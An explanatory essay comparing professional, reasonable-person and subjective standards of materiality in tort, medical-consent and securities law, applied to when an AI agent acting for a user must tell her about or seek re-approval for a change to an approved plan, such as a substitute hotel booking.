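# Reasonable-person and subjective standards of materiality, and which one an AI agent should apply when an approved plan changes

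## What does "material" mean, and whose judgement decides it?

In law, a fact is material when it is important enough to a decision that the person deciding must be told about it. Doctors must tell patients about the material risks of an operation, companies must not mislead investors about material facts, and auditors look for material errors in accounts. These fields disagree about whether to judge importance from the viewpoint of an imagined reasonable person or of the particular person who has to decide. The same question arises for AI agents, software systems that carry out long tasks on someone's behalf and sometimes find partway through that the agreed steps no longer work.

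Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip. The agent proposes flights, a hotel and a budget, and she accepts. The steps, limits and aims she accepted are the approved plan, and she is the agent's principal, the person for whom it acts. The hotel sells out before the agent can book it, but another hotel one kilometre away has rooms at the same price and in the same class. Booking it would be a plan change, which is any departure from the approved plan. The agent can book it and carry on, or stop and ask for her consent again (re-approval). Most users would not care about the kilometre, but this user has difficulty walking.

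### Whose view, and how much weight

Whether the kilometre is material depends on two choices that the word tends to run together.

One difference between standards of materiality is whose view counts. Under a professional standard, the discloser must disclose what a responsible member of their profession would, so an AI agent booking a trip would disclose what a good travel agent would. Under a reasonable-person standard, which lawyers also call objective, a fact is material if a reasonable person in the recipient's position would consider it important. Under a subjective standard, a fact is material if this particular recipient considers it important, whether or not anyone else would.

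The other choice is how much the fact must matter to the person. It might only need to interest her, or it might need to be significant enough that she would weigh it seriously, or decisive, so that she would choose differently because of it.

The hotel example shows that how high to set the threshold for materiality and whose judgement to use are separate choices. If the threshold is "significant", the answer depends on the person: a travel agent may well treat the swap as routine and a reasonable traveller would not mind it, but our user would. The answer can also change with the threshold when the person stays the same. The kilometre is significant to our user because it affects how she gets to everything else on the itinerary, but it may not be decisive. If every nearer hotel costs twice as much, she might take the room and pay for taxis. So a test with a high threshold can let the agent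 say nothing even if it considers only her, while a test with a low threshold can require a message even if it considers an imaginary traveller instead.

Legal definitions vary in the same way. Arizona courts, according to vLex's *13.4.3 Materiality of the Representation*, a page in a legal research database, have looked to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. There a matter is material if a reasonable man "would attach importance" to it in choosing what to do. Missouri courts have used a heavier formula, which vLex's *Section 8.10 Representation Must Be Material* (2016) quotes: the statement must be "likely to affect the conduct of a reasonable man". It is the same imaginary man in both states. But people attach importance to plenty of things and then go ahead anyway, so a fact can pass in Arizona and fail in Missouri. (Both formulas deal with false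 statements. A duty to speak up raises the same question about silence.)

### What the discloser has to know

Under the Torts Restatement, a matter that a reasonable man would consider unimportant is also material if the speaker "knows or has reason to know" that the recipient regards it as important, or is likely to. The test therefore has two limbs, one based on what a reasonable person would consider important and the other on what this recipient would, and a fact needs to meet only one. The "knows or has reason to know" requirement in the second limb is the knowledge condition.

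Contract law has a similar rule, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Materiality* (2016) illustrates with the sale of a house. A seller honestly but wrongly says that the house dates from 1922, when it dates from 1923. Hardly any buyer would mind, so the mistake is not material and the buyer cannot get out of the contract. It becomes material if the seller knew that this buyer had sentimental or other reasons for wanting a house from 1922. The contract rule, as quoted there, depends on what the speaker "knows", while the tort rule also covers what the speaker had reason to know.

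That wider scope matters in the hotel example. If the user once told the agent that she walks with a stick, the agent knows. If she never mentioned it but the approved plan includes wheelchair assistance at the airport, the agent has reason to know. If nothing indicates it, the second limb does not apply, and materiality depends on what would matter to a reasonable traveller.

A purely subjective standard has no such condition. New Mexico's jury instruction on negligent misrepresentation, reproduced in NMOneSource's *13-1632. Negligent misrepresentations*, comes close to being purely subjective. Under it, a misrepresentation is material if the speaker intended the other party to rely on it and the other party "did in fact rely". The instruction doesn't require the speaker to have known anything about the listener's concerns. It also brings in causation, the separate question of whether disclosure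 would have led to a different decision. A jury can apply this test because by the time of a trial the listener has acted and can testify about why, but the speaker had no such evidence when speaking.

An agent is in the speaker's position. Under a purely subjective standard, the same booking made on the same information can be right for one user and wrong for another, and the agent cannot tell which user it has. It must either ask every user about everything or guess. With a knowledge condition, the test depends on what the user has said and what follows from it, rather than on what is in her mind. The agent can examine that evidence before it books. However, a user whose concern does not show up in that evidence gets only the protection a reasonable person would get.

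Knowing the outcome can also distort a judgement made afterwards. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment by Susan and Gary LaBine in which mock jurors assessed how therapists had handled a potentially dangerous patient. When jurors learned that the patient had gone on to become violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% when they learned that no violence followed and 9% when they heard nothing about the outcome. The experiment was about negligence, but judgements about what someone "should have known" seem open to the same distortion. Once the user has struggled down that kilometre with a suitcase, the wheelchair request will seem a much clearer clue than it did at booking time.

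### What "reasonable" can mean

Two of the three standards for whose view counts can depend on the word "reasonable", either explicitly or through the idea of a responsible professional. The word is ambiguous, since it could refer to what people on average do or want, or to what they ideally ought to do or want. These meanings differ for the traveller too, because the average traveller skims a notice about a changed booking, while an ideal one reads it and checks the map.

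In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia 2018), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia tested how the amount people consider reasonable compares with what they consider average and ideal. Some participants estimated the average amount of something, others the ideal amount, and others the reasonable amount. His first experiment asked 48 people recruited online about twenty everyday quantities, such as hours of television a day, and compared their answers with averages and ideals from an earlier study of the word "normal" by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe. The reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the twenty quantities, where chance would give about a third. In a second experiment, 59 people imagined themselves on a jury, and the reasonable figure fell in between for 18 of twenty. The third experiment split 217 people into four groups and used thirteen quantities closer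 to real legal disputes. The reasonable and the "legally reasonable" figures each fell in between for 11 of the thirteen.

| Mean answers in the third experiment | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available medical details a patient wants to hear | 59% | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| Unexpected extra cost on a $10,000 building contract | $2,493 | $1,333 | $1,661 | $1,745 |
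| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28 | 35 | 32 | 31 |
| Weeks of delay on a building project | 13.6 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Hours taken to reflect on a risky business offer | 17.8 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 33.3 |

The last row breaks the pattern. Tobia concludes that reasonableness is partly statistical and partly prescriptive. He considers another explanation, that people disagree about the ideal and average out their disagreements. If so, the reasonable figure should fall on either side of the ideal about equally often, but it falls on the same side as the average far more than half the time.

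The evidence for the hybrid is weaker for the thirteen legal quantities when participants had no jury framing. In that case, adding the average to the ideal improved prediction little. A model using both beat the ideal alone by an evidence ratio of only about 2 to 1, compared with more than 1,000 to 1 in the other comparisons with that model. The pattern also describes groups, and Tobia allows that an individual's reasonable figure may not fall between that person's own average and ideal. The reasonable person in these data is a composite that may not resemble any particular user.

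The pattern largely holds outside the United States. Tobia and colleagues put 33 of these questions to 2,351 people in ten countries. In nine of them, the median reasonable answer was intermediate for at least 85% of the questions, and the share was also 85% among a small group of Polish legal experts. India was the exception at 30%, no better than chance. The Indian answers were odd in other ways too. For example, the "ideal" share of bullied schoolchildren was higher than the average share. These counts are generous because they treat an answer equal to the average or the ideal as intermediate. Without those ties, the share stays above half everywhere except India (0%) and Lithuania (48.5%).

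Germans thought 48 hours was reasonable notice from a landlord, while Americans thought 24 hours was. People in different countries seem to form their idea of a reasonable person in a similar way but arrive at different ideas, which is a difficulty for an agent with users in all of those countries.

Another candidate is the economic standard, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Jaeger (2021) tested this standard in four experiments, and participants' judgements followed what other people do and never depended on whether the precaution was worth its cost. In the first, as Tobia and colleagues describe it, 99 Americans were told that either 10% or 90% of people in the defendant's place would have taken the precaution, and separately that it was or was not cost-justified. The jury instruction they read used the phrase "ordinary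 care", which favours custom, but real instructions do the same. Training may also matter, since almost all of a small class of law and economics students applied the economic test when Jaeger piloted the materials on them. *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (Tobia, 2026), the latest review, rejects both the economic standard and a demanding moral one in favour of the intermediate standard.

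Data on how often users object to a changed hotel would not be enough to identify the reasonable traveller, because it would show only the average and, on Tobia's evidence, the average is only part of what people mean by "reasonable". Responses to the medical question suggest that a reasonable person wants more information than the average person does, since participants put the reasonable desire for information above the average one.

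### Where circumstances end and idiosyncrasies begin

A reasonable-person standard is based on an imaginary person "in the recipient's position", so its result depends largely on which facts count as part of that position. If this user's bad hip counts, a reasonable traveller in the same position would care about the kilometre, and the standard gives the same answer as a subjective one. If the hip doesn't count, the two standards conflict.

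*How to make a reasonable person*, by Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, notes that courts defining the reasonable person often take account of a defendant's physical disability and professional experience, but are less consistent about age, gender, culture and psychological conditions. The researchers tested which features ordinary people would include. Participants read eleven fictional cases in which a defendant had caused harm, each listing fifteen features of the defendant, which were demographic facts, dispositions and actions. Those asked what a reasonable person in the same situation would share with the defendant chose 59% of the features, while those asked what would differ chose only 6%, nearly all actions. Another group rated how suitable different versions of the reasonable person were as the standard, from 0 to 100. A generic version averaged 68, one sharing a demographic trait with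 the defendant 55, and one sharing a disposition 52. Opinion on the last two was split, with many ratings near the extremes. Ratings were higher when the shared trait was relevant to the outcome and normal, and slightly lower when it was under the person's control.

Those cases were about blaming people for their actions, and a user waiting to hear about her hotel has not done anything. Still, there is a strong case for counting difficulty in walking as a circumstance, because it affects how much the kilometre matters, is largely outside her control, and is the kind of trait courts already take into account.

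Other concerns are harder to place. One workable test is whether most people with the same trait would share the concern. Nearly anyone who walks with difficulty would mind an extra kilometre, whereas nothing obvious about the buyer of the 1922 house predicts the wish for that year. But the result depends on how the person is described. If the buyer is described as someone whose grandmother was born in 1922 and who has spent ten years looking for a house of exactly her age, most people who fit that description would care too. Tobia calls this the individualization problem. If we add age, ability, favourite colour, birthday and full name, "the reasonable person will just be the specific person", and the reasonable-person standard becomes the subjective one. The knowledge problem also returns, because even if "position" is read broadly enough to include the hip, an agent can't know about the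 hip if nobody has mentioned it, any more than it could know about a whim.

### Silence and interruption

An agent can make two kinds of error under any of these standards. It can fail to mention a change that mattered, and the user finds out when the taxi drops her at the wrong hotel. It can also interrupt many travellers to ask about immaterial changes they would have approved, and if some of them are asleep, the last room may go to someone else before they answer.

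The choice of whose view counts largely determines which users miss news they needed and which are interrupted unnecessarily. Under a reasonable-person standard, people with unusual needs may not be told about changes that matter to them. Under a purely subjective standard, a cautious agent interrupts everyone. The threshold for how much a change must matter affects all users, since lowering it means that the agent misses fewer important changes but asks more questions. A two-limb test reduces the number of missed changes for users whose needs the agent knew or should have known. It doesn't reduce interruptions, because the second limb can only add to what the first requires. For example, a user who has told the agent that she doesn't mind where she sleeps would still be told of a change if a reasonable traveller would want to know.

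## What must a doctor tell a patient?

An operation can do harm even when the surgeon performs it perfectly, and patients cannot weigh a risk they have not been told about. Courts in English-speaking countries therefore require doctors to disclose a treatment's material risks in advance, but they have long disagreed about who decides which risks are material. English judges first let the medical profession decide. Courts in the United States, Canada and Australia began to judge materiality from the patient's point of view, and the UK Supreme Court followed in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), which adopted a two-part test.

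### What other doctors would have said

In August 1954 John Bolam, a salesman suffering from depression, had electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to cause a seizure. The hospital gave him no relaxant drug and hardly restrained him, and the seizure drove the heads of his thigh bones through his hip sockets. Nobody had warned him that he might break a bone, a risk his consultant put at 1 in 10,000.

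In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the doctors who testified disagreed about warning patients of risks. A psychiatrist who testified for Bolam thought it wrong not to warn a patient who could understand, though he accepted that other competent doctors might disagree. The consultant who had recommended the treatment mentioned the risks only to patients who asked. Mr Justice McNair, sitting in the Queen's Bench Division, told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors think differently. He applied this rule to the lack of a warning as well as to the lack of the drug.

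This is the professional standard, which lawyers usually call the Bolam test. It suits choices of technique, because judges are badly placed to pick between two respectable ways of giving a treatment. It gives stranger results for warnings. The first psychiatrist would have told a patient about the risks, while the second would have done so only if the patient asked. Both doctors would have met the standard, although their patients needed the information equally.

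The House of Lords returned to the question in *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985). An operation to relieve pain in Mrs Sidaway's neck, shoulder and arm had left her severely disabled. The operation carried a 1 to 2% risk of damage to the spinal cord and nerve roots. Her surgeon had died and she could not prove what he had told her, so her claim failed regardless of which test applied. The judges still set out several different views of what the law required.

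Lord Diplock applied the Bolam test without reservation. He thought unrequested information about risks could only deter patients from treatment that was good for them. Lord Bridge applied the test "primarily", with two exceptions. A doctor had to answer a patient's specific questions truthfully, and a judge could overrule the profession where a warning was obviously necessary for an informed choice, as with a 10% risk of a stroke. Lord Scarman refused to apply the test to warnings. He argued that a patient may have "circumstances, objectives, and values" unknown to the doctor that lead her to a decision other than the medically obvious one. His test was whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think the risk significant.

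Lord Bridge's exception for questions is hard to reconcile with the rule that medical opinion decides what a doctor should disclose. A patient's question doesn't change what doctors consider proper, so under that rule it cannot make any difference. The High Court of Australia made this argument against the English approach in *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992). The exception makes sense only if warnings are meant to help the patient decide, and in that case there is little reason to let doctors' usual practice determine what she is told.

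### A reasonable person in the patient's position

In 1959, nineteen-year-old Jerry Canterbury had severe pain between his shoulder blades, and a neurosurgeon, William Spence, recommended an operation. Canterbury's mother asked whether it was serious, and Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation." That February, Spence removed part of one of Canterbury's vertebrae. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. Spence testified that about 1% of these operations could lead to paralysis even without a fall. He thought it was bad practice to tell patients this because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

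Most American courts that had considered the matter judged doctors' warnings by what doctors customarily said. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that approach. The judges doubted that any real custom existed. They worried that doctors who testified about one might only be giving their personal opinions, and that a court could mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of saying nothing. They also thought that a rule based on custom let doctors make a decision that belonged to patients. A surgeon may know from training how often paralysis follows an operation, but that doesn't qualify him to decide how much a particular patient should mind the risk.

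The judges conceded that a purely subjective standard would be best for patients. Under it, Spence would have had to disclose every risk that Canterbury himself would have thought significant. They rejected it because a doctor could hardly know what a patient considered material and would have to "second-guess" the patient. They held that liability should depend on foresight, not hindsight. A risk is therefore material if it would probably seem significant to a reasonable person deciding about the treatment "in what the physician knows or should know to be the patient's position".

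The knowledge condition here applies to the patient's position. Suppose an operation carries a tiny risk of numbness in one fingertip, and the surgeon knows that the patient plays the violin for a living. The imaginary patient is then a reasonable violinist, and the risk is material. But suppose the real patient has also told the surgeon about a dread of numbness that no reasonable violinist would share. It is unclear whether this makes any difference, because the imaginary patient who weighs the risk is still reasonable.

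The court allowed doctors to leave out dangers that people of average sophistication know about, such as infection, and any the patient had already discovered. It ordered a new trial without finding Spence liable, leaving a jury to decide whether a 1% risk of paralysis was serious enough to require a warning.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar view of the duty in Reibl v Hughes (1980). It said that letting expert witnesses settle which risks were material would "hand over to the medical profession the entire question" of what patients should be told. Some American states still use a professional standard, while others base the duty on what a reasonable patient would want to know.

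### Adding the particular patient

Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. Nearly forty years later, an eye surgeon, Christopher Rogers, advised her that an operation on that eye would improve its appearance and probably restore some sight. The operation did not help, and it triggered sympathetic ophthalmia, in which surgery on one eye leads to inflammation in the other. She lost the sight in her good left eye. The condition followed about 1 in 14,000 such operations, or slightly more when the eye had an old penetrating injury, as hers did.

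According to the trial judge, Whitaker had "incessantly" questioned Rogers about complications. The day before the operation, she asked whether her good eye could be covered to protect it. She never asked whether surgery on the right eye could affect the left, and Rogers testified that it had not occurred to him to mention the condition. Some reputable doctors would have warned her and others would not, so Rogers would have had a strong defence under the Bolam test.

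The High Court of Australia upheld her award of $808,564.38. Like Lord Scarman, it treated a risk as material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant. It also added a second limb, which covers any risk that this particular patient would probably care about, as long as the doctor knew or should have known that she would.

Whitaker could probably have won without the second limb, even though her anxiety makes this look like a case about an unusual patient. Having only one good eye was part of her position, and almost anyone in that position would care about losing it. Sympathetic ophthalmia was the only complication discussed at the trial that could leave her blind in both eyes. The second limb would have mattered more for a patient with two healthy eyes who was just as anxious and told the surgeon so.

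### The test in Montgomery

Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger, especially around the shoulders. In a vaginal birth she had a 9 to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head emerges but the shoulders get stuck. Doctors can usually free the baby with simple manoeuvres. When the mother is diabetic, shoulder dystocia injures the nerves of the baby's arm in about 0.2% of cases, and in fewer than 0.1% it traps the umbilical cord in a way that can cause cerebral palsy or death.

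Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention shoulder dystocia. She believed that the risk of serious injury was very small and that diabetic women who heard about it would ask for caesareans, which she thought were not in mothers' interests. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried her baby was too big. McLellan said she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked about it specifically. During the birth the baby's shoulders stuck, and he was delivered twelve minutes after his head appeared. He was left with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

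The Scottish courts applied the professional standard and found for the health board. They also held that Montgomery's worries were too general to count as questions under Lord Bridge's exception. All seven judges of the UK Supreme Court disagreed. They pointed out that patients who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it, so a duty triggered by specific questions does not help the people who most need information. They also thought the Bolam test could permit differences between doctors that reflected how much respect each doctor thought patients deserved rather than medical science.

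The court replaced it with the two-limb test from Rogers, and almost every phrase in that test affects what a doctor has to disclose.

A doctor must take "reasonable care to ensure that the patient is aware" of material risks. The doctor doesn't have to guarantee that the patient will understand them, but handing over a form is not enough. The judges also warned against "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she cannot be expected to grasp. Saying more is not always safer, because a long list can hide the one risk that matters to her.

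Whether a risk is material depends on "the circumstances of the particular case". A hospital cannot settle this in advance by listing the risks of each operation, because the same risk may matter to one patient and not to another.

Under the first limb, a risk is material if "a reasonable person in the patient's position" would think it important. Montgomery's height and diabetes are clearly part of her position, but it is less clear whether her beliefs, fears and ambitions are. The legal scholars Rob Heywood and José Miola suggested that physical characteristics should come under the first limb, and views, eccentricities and religious beliefs under the second. *Hii Chii Kok v (1) Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien* (Austin, 2019) explains that Singapore's Court of Appeal later divided the limbs differently. The court gave the example of an aspiring model facing a slight risk of scarring. Her ambition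 is part of her position, so the doctor must mention the risk because a reasonable aspiring model would care about it. The second limb then covers only concerns that the patient has raised, through questions or otherwise.

The choice matters because the first limb, unlike the definition in Canterbury, does not mention what the doctor knew about the patient's position. Only the second limb includes a knowledge condition, but the condition seems to apply to hidden circumstances under both. Read literally, the first limb would require a doctor to disclose the risk of a scar to a model who had never mentioned modelling, which can hardly be the intention. The duty is only one of reasonable care, and the UK Supreme Court explained that it depends on the patient's needs and circumstances "to the extent that they are or ought to be known to the doctor".

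The threshold is that the person "would be likely to attach significance to the risk", so a woman who would have chosen a vaginal birth anyway could still be entitled to hear about shoulder dystocia. The judges also preferred "significant" to Lord Bridge's "substantial", because the relevance of a risk doesn't depend only on its size.

The two limbs of the test are joined by "or", so the second can add to the risks a doctor must disclose but never remove any, even for a patient who seems fearless. If they were joined by "and", a doctor would have to disclose only the risks that met both limbs, and unusual patients would hear less than ordinary ones.

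The second limb applies where the doctor "is or should reasonably be aware" of the particular patient's concern. The words "should reasonably" cover a doctor who missed an obvious clue, such as Montgomery's repeated worries about the size of her baby, but don't require the doctor to discover everything. *R.I.P. Sidaway* (Heywood, 2015) notes that doctors must do something to find out what each patient needs to know but "can only be expected to do so much". It adds that courts have yet to say what steps doctors must take when a patient asks nothing.

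Singapore's version is stricter with silent patients, since its second limb seems to require them to speak up. This looks like the requirement that the British judges rejected, but Austin argues that there is no real conflict. One reason to agree is that the first limb already covers many concerns a patient doesn't voice, such as the model's.

Under the second limb, a patient's concern counts even if it is unreasonable, as long as the doctor knew or should have known about it. Lady Hale, agreeing with the other judges in a separate opinion, said that a woman may value a natural birth enough to accept its dangers, or may give it up to avoid them, whatever doctors think of her reasons.

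Montgomery herself, like Whitaker, probably did not need the second limb. Lady Hale thought any reasonable mother would want to consider the risks of shoulder dystocia. Heywood agrees that a reasonable-patient standard would have required disclosure of a 10% risk. He thinks courts could in principle have reached similar results by taking the words "in the patient's position" seriously, but that the second limb is still needed because courts had too often overlooked the patient's circumstances.

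### Why materiality is not a percentage

The UK Supreme Court said that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages". Whether a risk is material depends not only on its size but also on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much she could gain from the treatment, and what the alternatives are and how risky they are. A 1% risk may be worth taking to cure a fatal disease but not to remove a small scar.

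The leading cases bear this out.

| Case | Risk not mentioned | Estimated frequency | Whose view of its importance counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolam (1957) | Fracture during electroconvulsive therapy | 1 in 10,000 | Responsible doctors |
| Canterbury (1972) | Paralysis after spinal surgery | About 1% | A reasonable person in the patient's known position |
| Sidaway (1985) | Damage to the spinal cord or nerve roots | 1 to 2% | Mainly responsible doctors |
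| Rogers (1992) | Inflammation that can blind the other eye | About 1 in 14,000 | A reasonable person in the patient's position, or this patient if the doctor knew or should have known |
| Montgomery (2015) | Shoulder dystocia in a diabetic mother | 9 to 10% | The same as in Rogers |

The doctor had to disclose the rarest of these risks because it threatened the only eye Whitaker could see with. English judges applying the Montgomery test have likewise treated a 1 in 50,000 risk of a clot in the lung as material (Spencer v Hillingdon, 2015) and a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fetal abnormality as immaterial (A v East Kent, 2015).

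A percentage also depends on how the risk is described. The Scottish courts had looked at the chance that Montgomery's baby would be gravely injured, which was tiny. The UK Supreme Court looked at the chance of shoulder dystocia, which was 9 to 10%. It pointed out that shoulder dystocia is a major emergency in itself and can tear the mother badly or force doctors to cut through the joint at the front of her pelvis. McLellan had counted only permanent harm to the baby, which left out much of what a mother might care about.

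### When a doctor may say less

A patient's wishes can reduce what a doctor must tell her, but only if she herself chooses not to know. The UK Supreme Court compared a patient who makes this choice to someone who ignores the leaflet in a packet of medicine, and held that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who has made it clear that she doesn't want to. The doctor may have to judge whether she has made it clear, but this takes no medical expertise. A doctor who merely guesses that she would be indifferent, or would rather not know, is not excused from discussing the risks.

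Doctors may also treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without discussing risks. They may withhold information if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health. Lawyers call this the therapeutic exception, and it could easily defeat the whole rule. Spence and McLellan both kept quiet partly because they expected a warning to put patients off the treatment they recommended. The judges in both cases held that this did not justify their silence. The harm has to come from hearing the information, as when a patient becomes too distressed to think, and not from the choice she might then make.

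The UK Supreme Court also answered several objections to its test. Patients who would rather trust their doctors than hear everything that could go wrong can decline the information. Appointments are short, but professional guidance had long called for much the same conversation, and doctors in other countries had presumably adapted to similar rules. In response to the concern about lawsuits, the judges thought, plausibly but without citing evidence, that a patient who has knowingly accepted a risk may be less inclined to sue if it happens.

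The judges accepted that outcomes in court would become harder to predict, in order to protect patients from risks those patients would have chosen to avoid. Under the professional standard, a doctor can usually defend herself by finding respectable colleagues who would have acted as she did. Under the two-limb test, she must anticipate how a judge will later see her patient's circumstances. Heywood did not expect a large rise in claims, but he agreed that results would be less predictable, especially for small risks of severe harm.

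### Which alternatives to mention

Under Montgomery, a doctor must also tell the patient about "any reasonable alternative or variant treatments", because a patient can't judge the risks of a vaginal birth without knowing that a caesarean is possible. The court didn't specify who decides which alternatives are reasonable. In McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board (2023), the same court held that a doctor may leave out a treatment she does not consider reasonable if a responsible body of doctors would support her view, but she must tell the patient about all the remaining alternatives. Patients therefore have less say over which options they are told about than over what they are told about each one.

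This division makes some sense, because whether a drug has any realistic chance of working is a medical question. But doctors' values can influence the list as easily as they influenced McLellan's silence. Whether a treatment with a poor chance of success is worth trying depends partly on how badly the patient wants to avoid the other treatments.

Singapore gave doctors a larger role in deciding what to disclose. In 2010, scans of Hii Chii Kok showed two lumps in his pancreas that might have been cancerous, though other results conflicted. His doctors explained the uncertainty and discussed four options with him, including waiting six months and scanning again. He chose a major operation to remove part of his pancreas, and the lumps turned out to be harmless. The surgical join later broke down, and he needed further surgery.

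Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected his claim in 2017 because it found that his doctors had advised him properly. According to Austin, the court also adopted a three-stage test in the case. In the first stage, the only one judged from the patient's viewpoint, the patient must show that the missing information was relevant and material, either to a reasonable patient in the same position or, as the doctor knew, to this particular patient. The court then considers whether the doctor had the information and, if so, whether there was a good reason to withhold it.

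In 2020, Singapore's Parliament passed a statute that moved the law further towards a standard set by doctors. Under the statute, a doctor's advice must be what respected peers would accept. The peers' opinion counts only if it takes account of the information that a person in the patient's circumstances would reasonably need, and of what the doctor knew, or should have known, was material to this particular patient. A professional standard can therefore require doctors to consider the patient's point of view while leaving their peers to judge how well they did so.

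### Would a warning have changed the decision?

A patient who shows that her doctor should have warned her must also prove causation, which usually means showing that she would have refused the treatment, or chosen a different one, if she had known. In Bolam's case nobody had asked him what he would have done. McNair told the jury that any answer they gave would be speculation, and that unless Bolam had satisfied them that he would have refused, there was "really nothing in this point".

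Asking the patient whether he would have refused the treatment doesn't solve the problem, because he answers after the harm has happened. The D.C. Circuit thought that his answer was hardly more than a guess, and that relying on it would expose doctors to "the patient's hindsight and bitterness". Even an honest patient may be unable to remember how he thought when paralysis was only a remote possibility. The court therefore chose an objective test of causation, under which the patient wins only if a prudent person in his position would have refused the treatment after a proper warning. The patient's own testimony is still relevant under this test, but not decisive.

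Hindsight is a real problem, as the LaBines' experiment with mock jurors suggests, but the court could have addressed it by requiring better evidence of what Canterbury would have done. Instead, it asked what a reasonable person would have done. That question is easier to answer, but it leaves out the patient whose right to choose the rule was meant to protect.

In Scott v. Bradford (1979), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma adopted a subjective test of causation, which depends on what the individual patient would have decided. The court objected that under an objective test, patients who would refuse an operation that most people would accept lose the right to decide for themselves, because a court holds them to a choice they wouldn't have made.

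The Supreme Court of Canada took a middle way in Reibl v Hughes. Reibl had a stroke after an operation on an artery in his neck. He was close to earning a pension, and would lose both his work and the pension if he had a stroke before he qualified. Under the "modified objective" test, the court considered what a reasonable person would have done in the patient's particular circumstances. It counted the pension among them and found that a reasonable person so close to earning it would have put off the operation. In Arndt v Smith (1997), which concerned a doctor's failure to explain the dangers of chickenpox in pregnancy, the court kept this test and held that a patient's reasonable beliefs and fears also count.

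These three tests can give different answers for a patient who is honest but unusual. Suppose a woman needs a routine operation for back pain. Her brother lost the use of his legs after a similar operation, and she tells her surgeon she would rather live with the pain than accept any risk of that. The surgeon knows the operation carries a 1 in 5,000 risk of paralysis but doesn't mention it. The operation leaves her paralysed, and everyone believes her when she says she would have refused it if she had known, though most people with her pain would have gone ahead.

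She easily meets the second limb of the Montgomery test, since the surgeon knew what she cared about. But if the court applies an objective test of causation, she probably loses, because a prudent person would have had the operation. The law would have given her a right to information because she was unusual and then denied her compensation for the same reason. Canterbury at least avoids this inconsistency by using a reasonable person at both stages. A subjective test of causation lets her win and fits the second limb much better. Under the modified objective test, the result depends on whether her fear is reasonable, and a court might well find that it is, given what happened to her brother. If the fear came from a horoscope, she would probably lose, even though she would have refused just as firmly.

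Under the subjective test, a patient can also succeed by lying or because she has persuaded herself that she would have refused. What she said before the treatment can reduce that risk. The second limb helps because, if the doctor knew about the patient's concern, the patient must have expressed or shown it before anything went wrong. In Whitaker's case, the trial judge accepted that she would have refused surgery if warned, and the High Court of Australia later noted that she had shown anxious concern about the risks.

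British courts ask what the particular patient would have done if warned of the risk, and hindsight can affect the patient's answer. In *Montgomery*, the trial judge suspected that it had, and did not believe Montgomery's evidence that she would have chosen a caesarean. To decide what she would have chosen, the UK Supreme Court relied heavily on the testimony of her obstetrician, McLellan, who had no reason to exaggerate on this point. McLellan said that Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for a caesarean, and that this was why she had not mentioned the risk. Montgomery's worries during the pregnancy also supported her evidence. The judges added that courts must imagine a conversation in which the doctor does not press the patient to accept her recommendation. Montgomery had said she was "not arrogant enough to demand a caesarean section" that nobody had offered, but this revealed little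 about what she would have chosen if McLellan had offered one.

Patients can still lose under this approach if the court finds that they would have consented anyway. In Diamond v Royal Devon (2019), a woman had a hernia repaired with surgical mesh, and her surgeon had not explained the problems it might cause in a future pregnancy. The trial judge found that she would have agreed to the mesh even if he had, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. It accepted that rationality should not be the only test of what a patient would have chosen, and that a court should also consider her character and circumstances. Whether a choice would have been sensible is still evidence of whether she would have made it.

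Some patients cannot honestly say what they would have done if they had been warned. In Chester v Afshar (2004), a surgeon had not mentioned a 1 to 2% risk of serious nerve damage from a back operation, and the damage occurred. The trial judge found that, if warned, Chester would have taken further advice before deciding and would not have had surgery that day. But according to Humphreys' *Negligence in failure to warn patient of slight inherent risk in surgery*, she did not claim that she would never have had the operation. A later operation would have carried the same risk. A majority of the House of Lords still decided that the failure to warn had caused her injury. According to Heywood, this departed from the traditional rules of causation to protect patients' autonomy, and academic lawyers have criticised it ever since. In Montgomery's case, the UK Supreme Court did not have to say how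 far the exception goes, because it was satisfied that she would have chosen a caesarean.

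## Why does securities law ask about a reasonable investor?

A doctor can ask a patient what she cares about, but a company whose shares trade on a stock exchange publishes one document for thousands of people it has never met. US securities law, which governs shares, bonds and similar investments, forbids the company to mislead these people about material facts. Courts judge whether a fact is material only from the viewpoint of a reasonable investor, even where the company knows that some investors have unusual concerns.

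### What TSC's shareholders weren't told

In February 1969, National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries' voting shares from TSC's founder and his family. The founder and his son resigned from TSC's board, and five National nominees joined it. That October, the board agreed to sell all of TSC's assets to National. In return, TSC's shareholders would get National preferred shares and warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price. The two companies then sent out a proxy statement, the document managers use to seek shareholders' votes, and recommended the deal. The shareholders approved it.

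A shareholder called Northway sued over omissions from the proxy statement. The statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, or that another National executive chaired TSC's executive committee. It also left out that both companies had told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator, that National "may be deemed" TSC's parent company.

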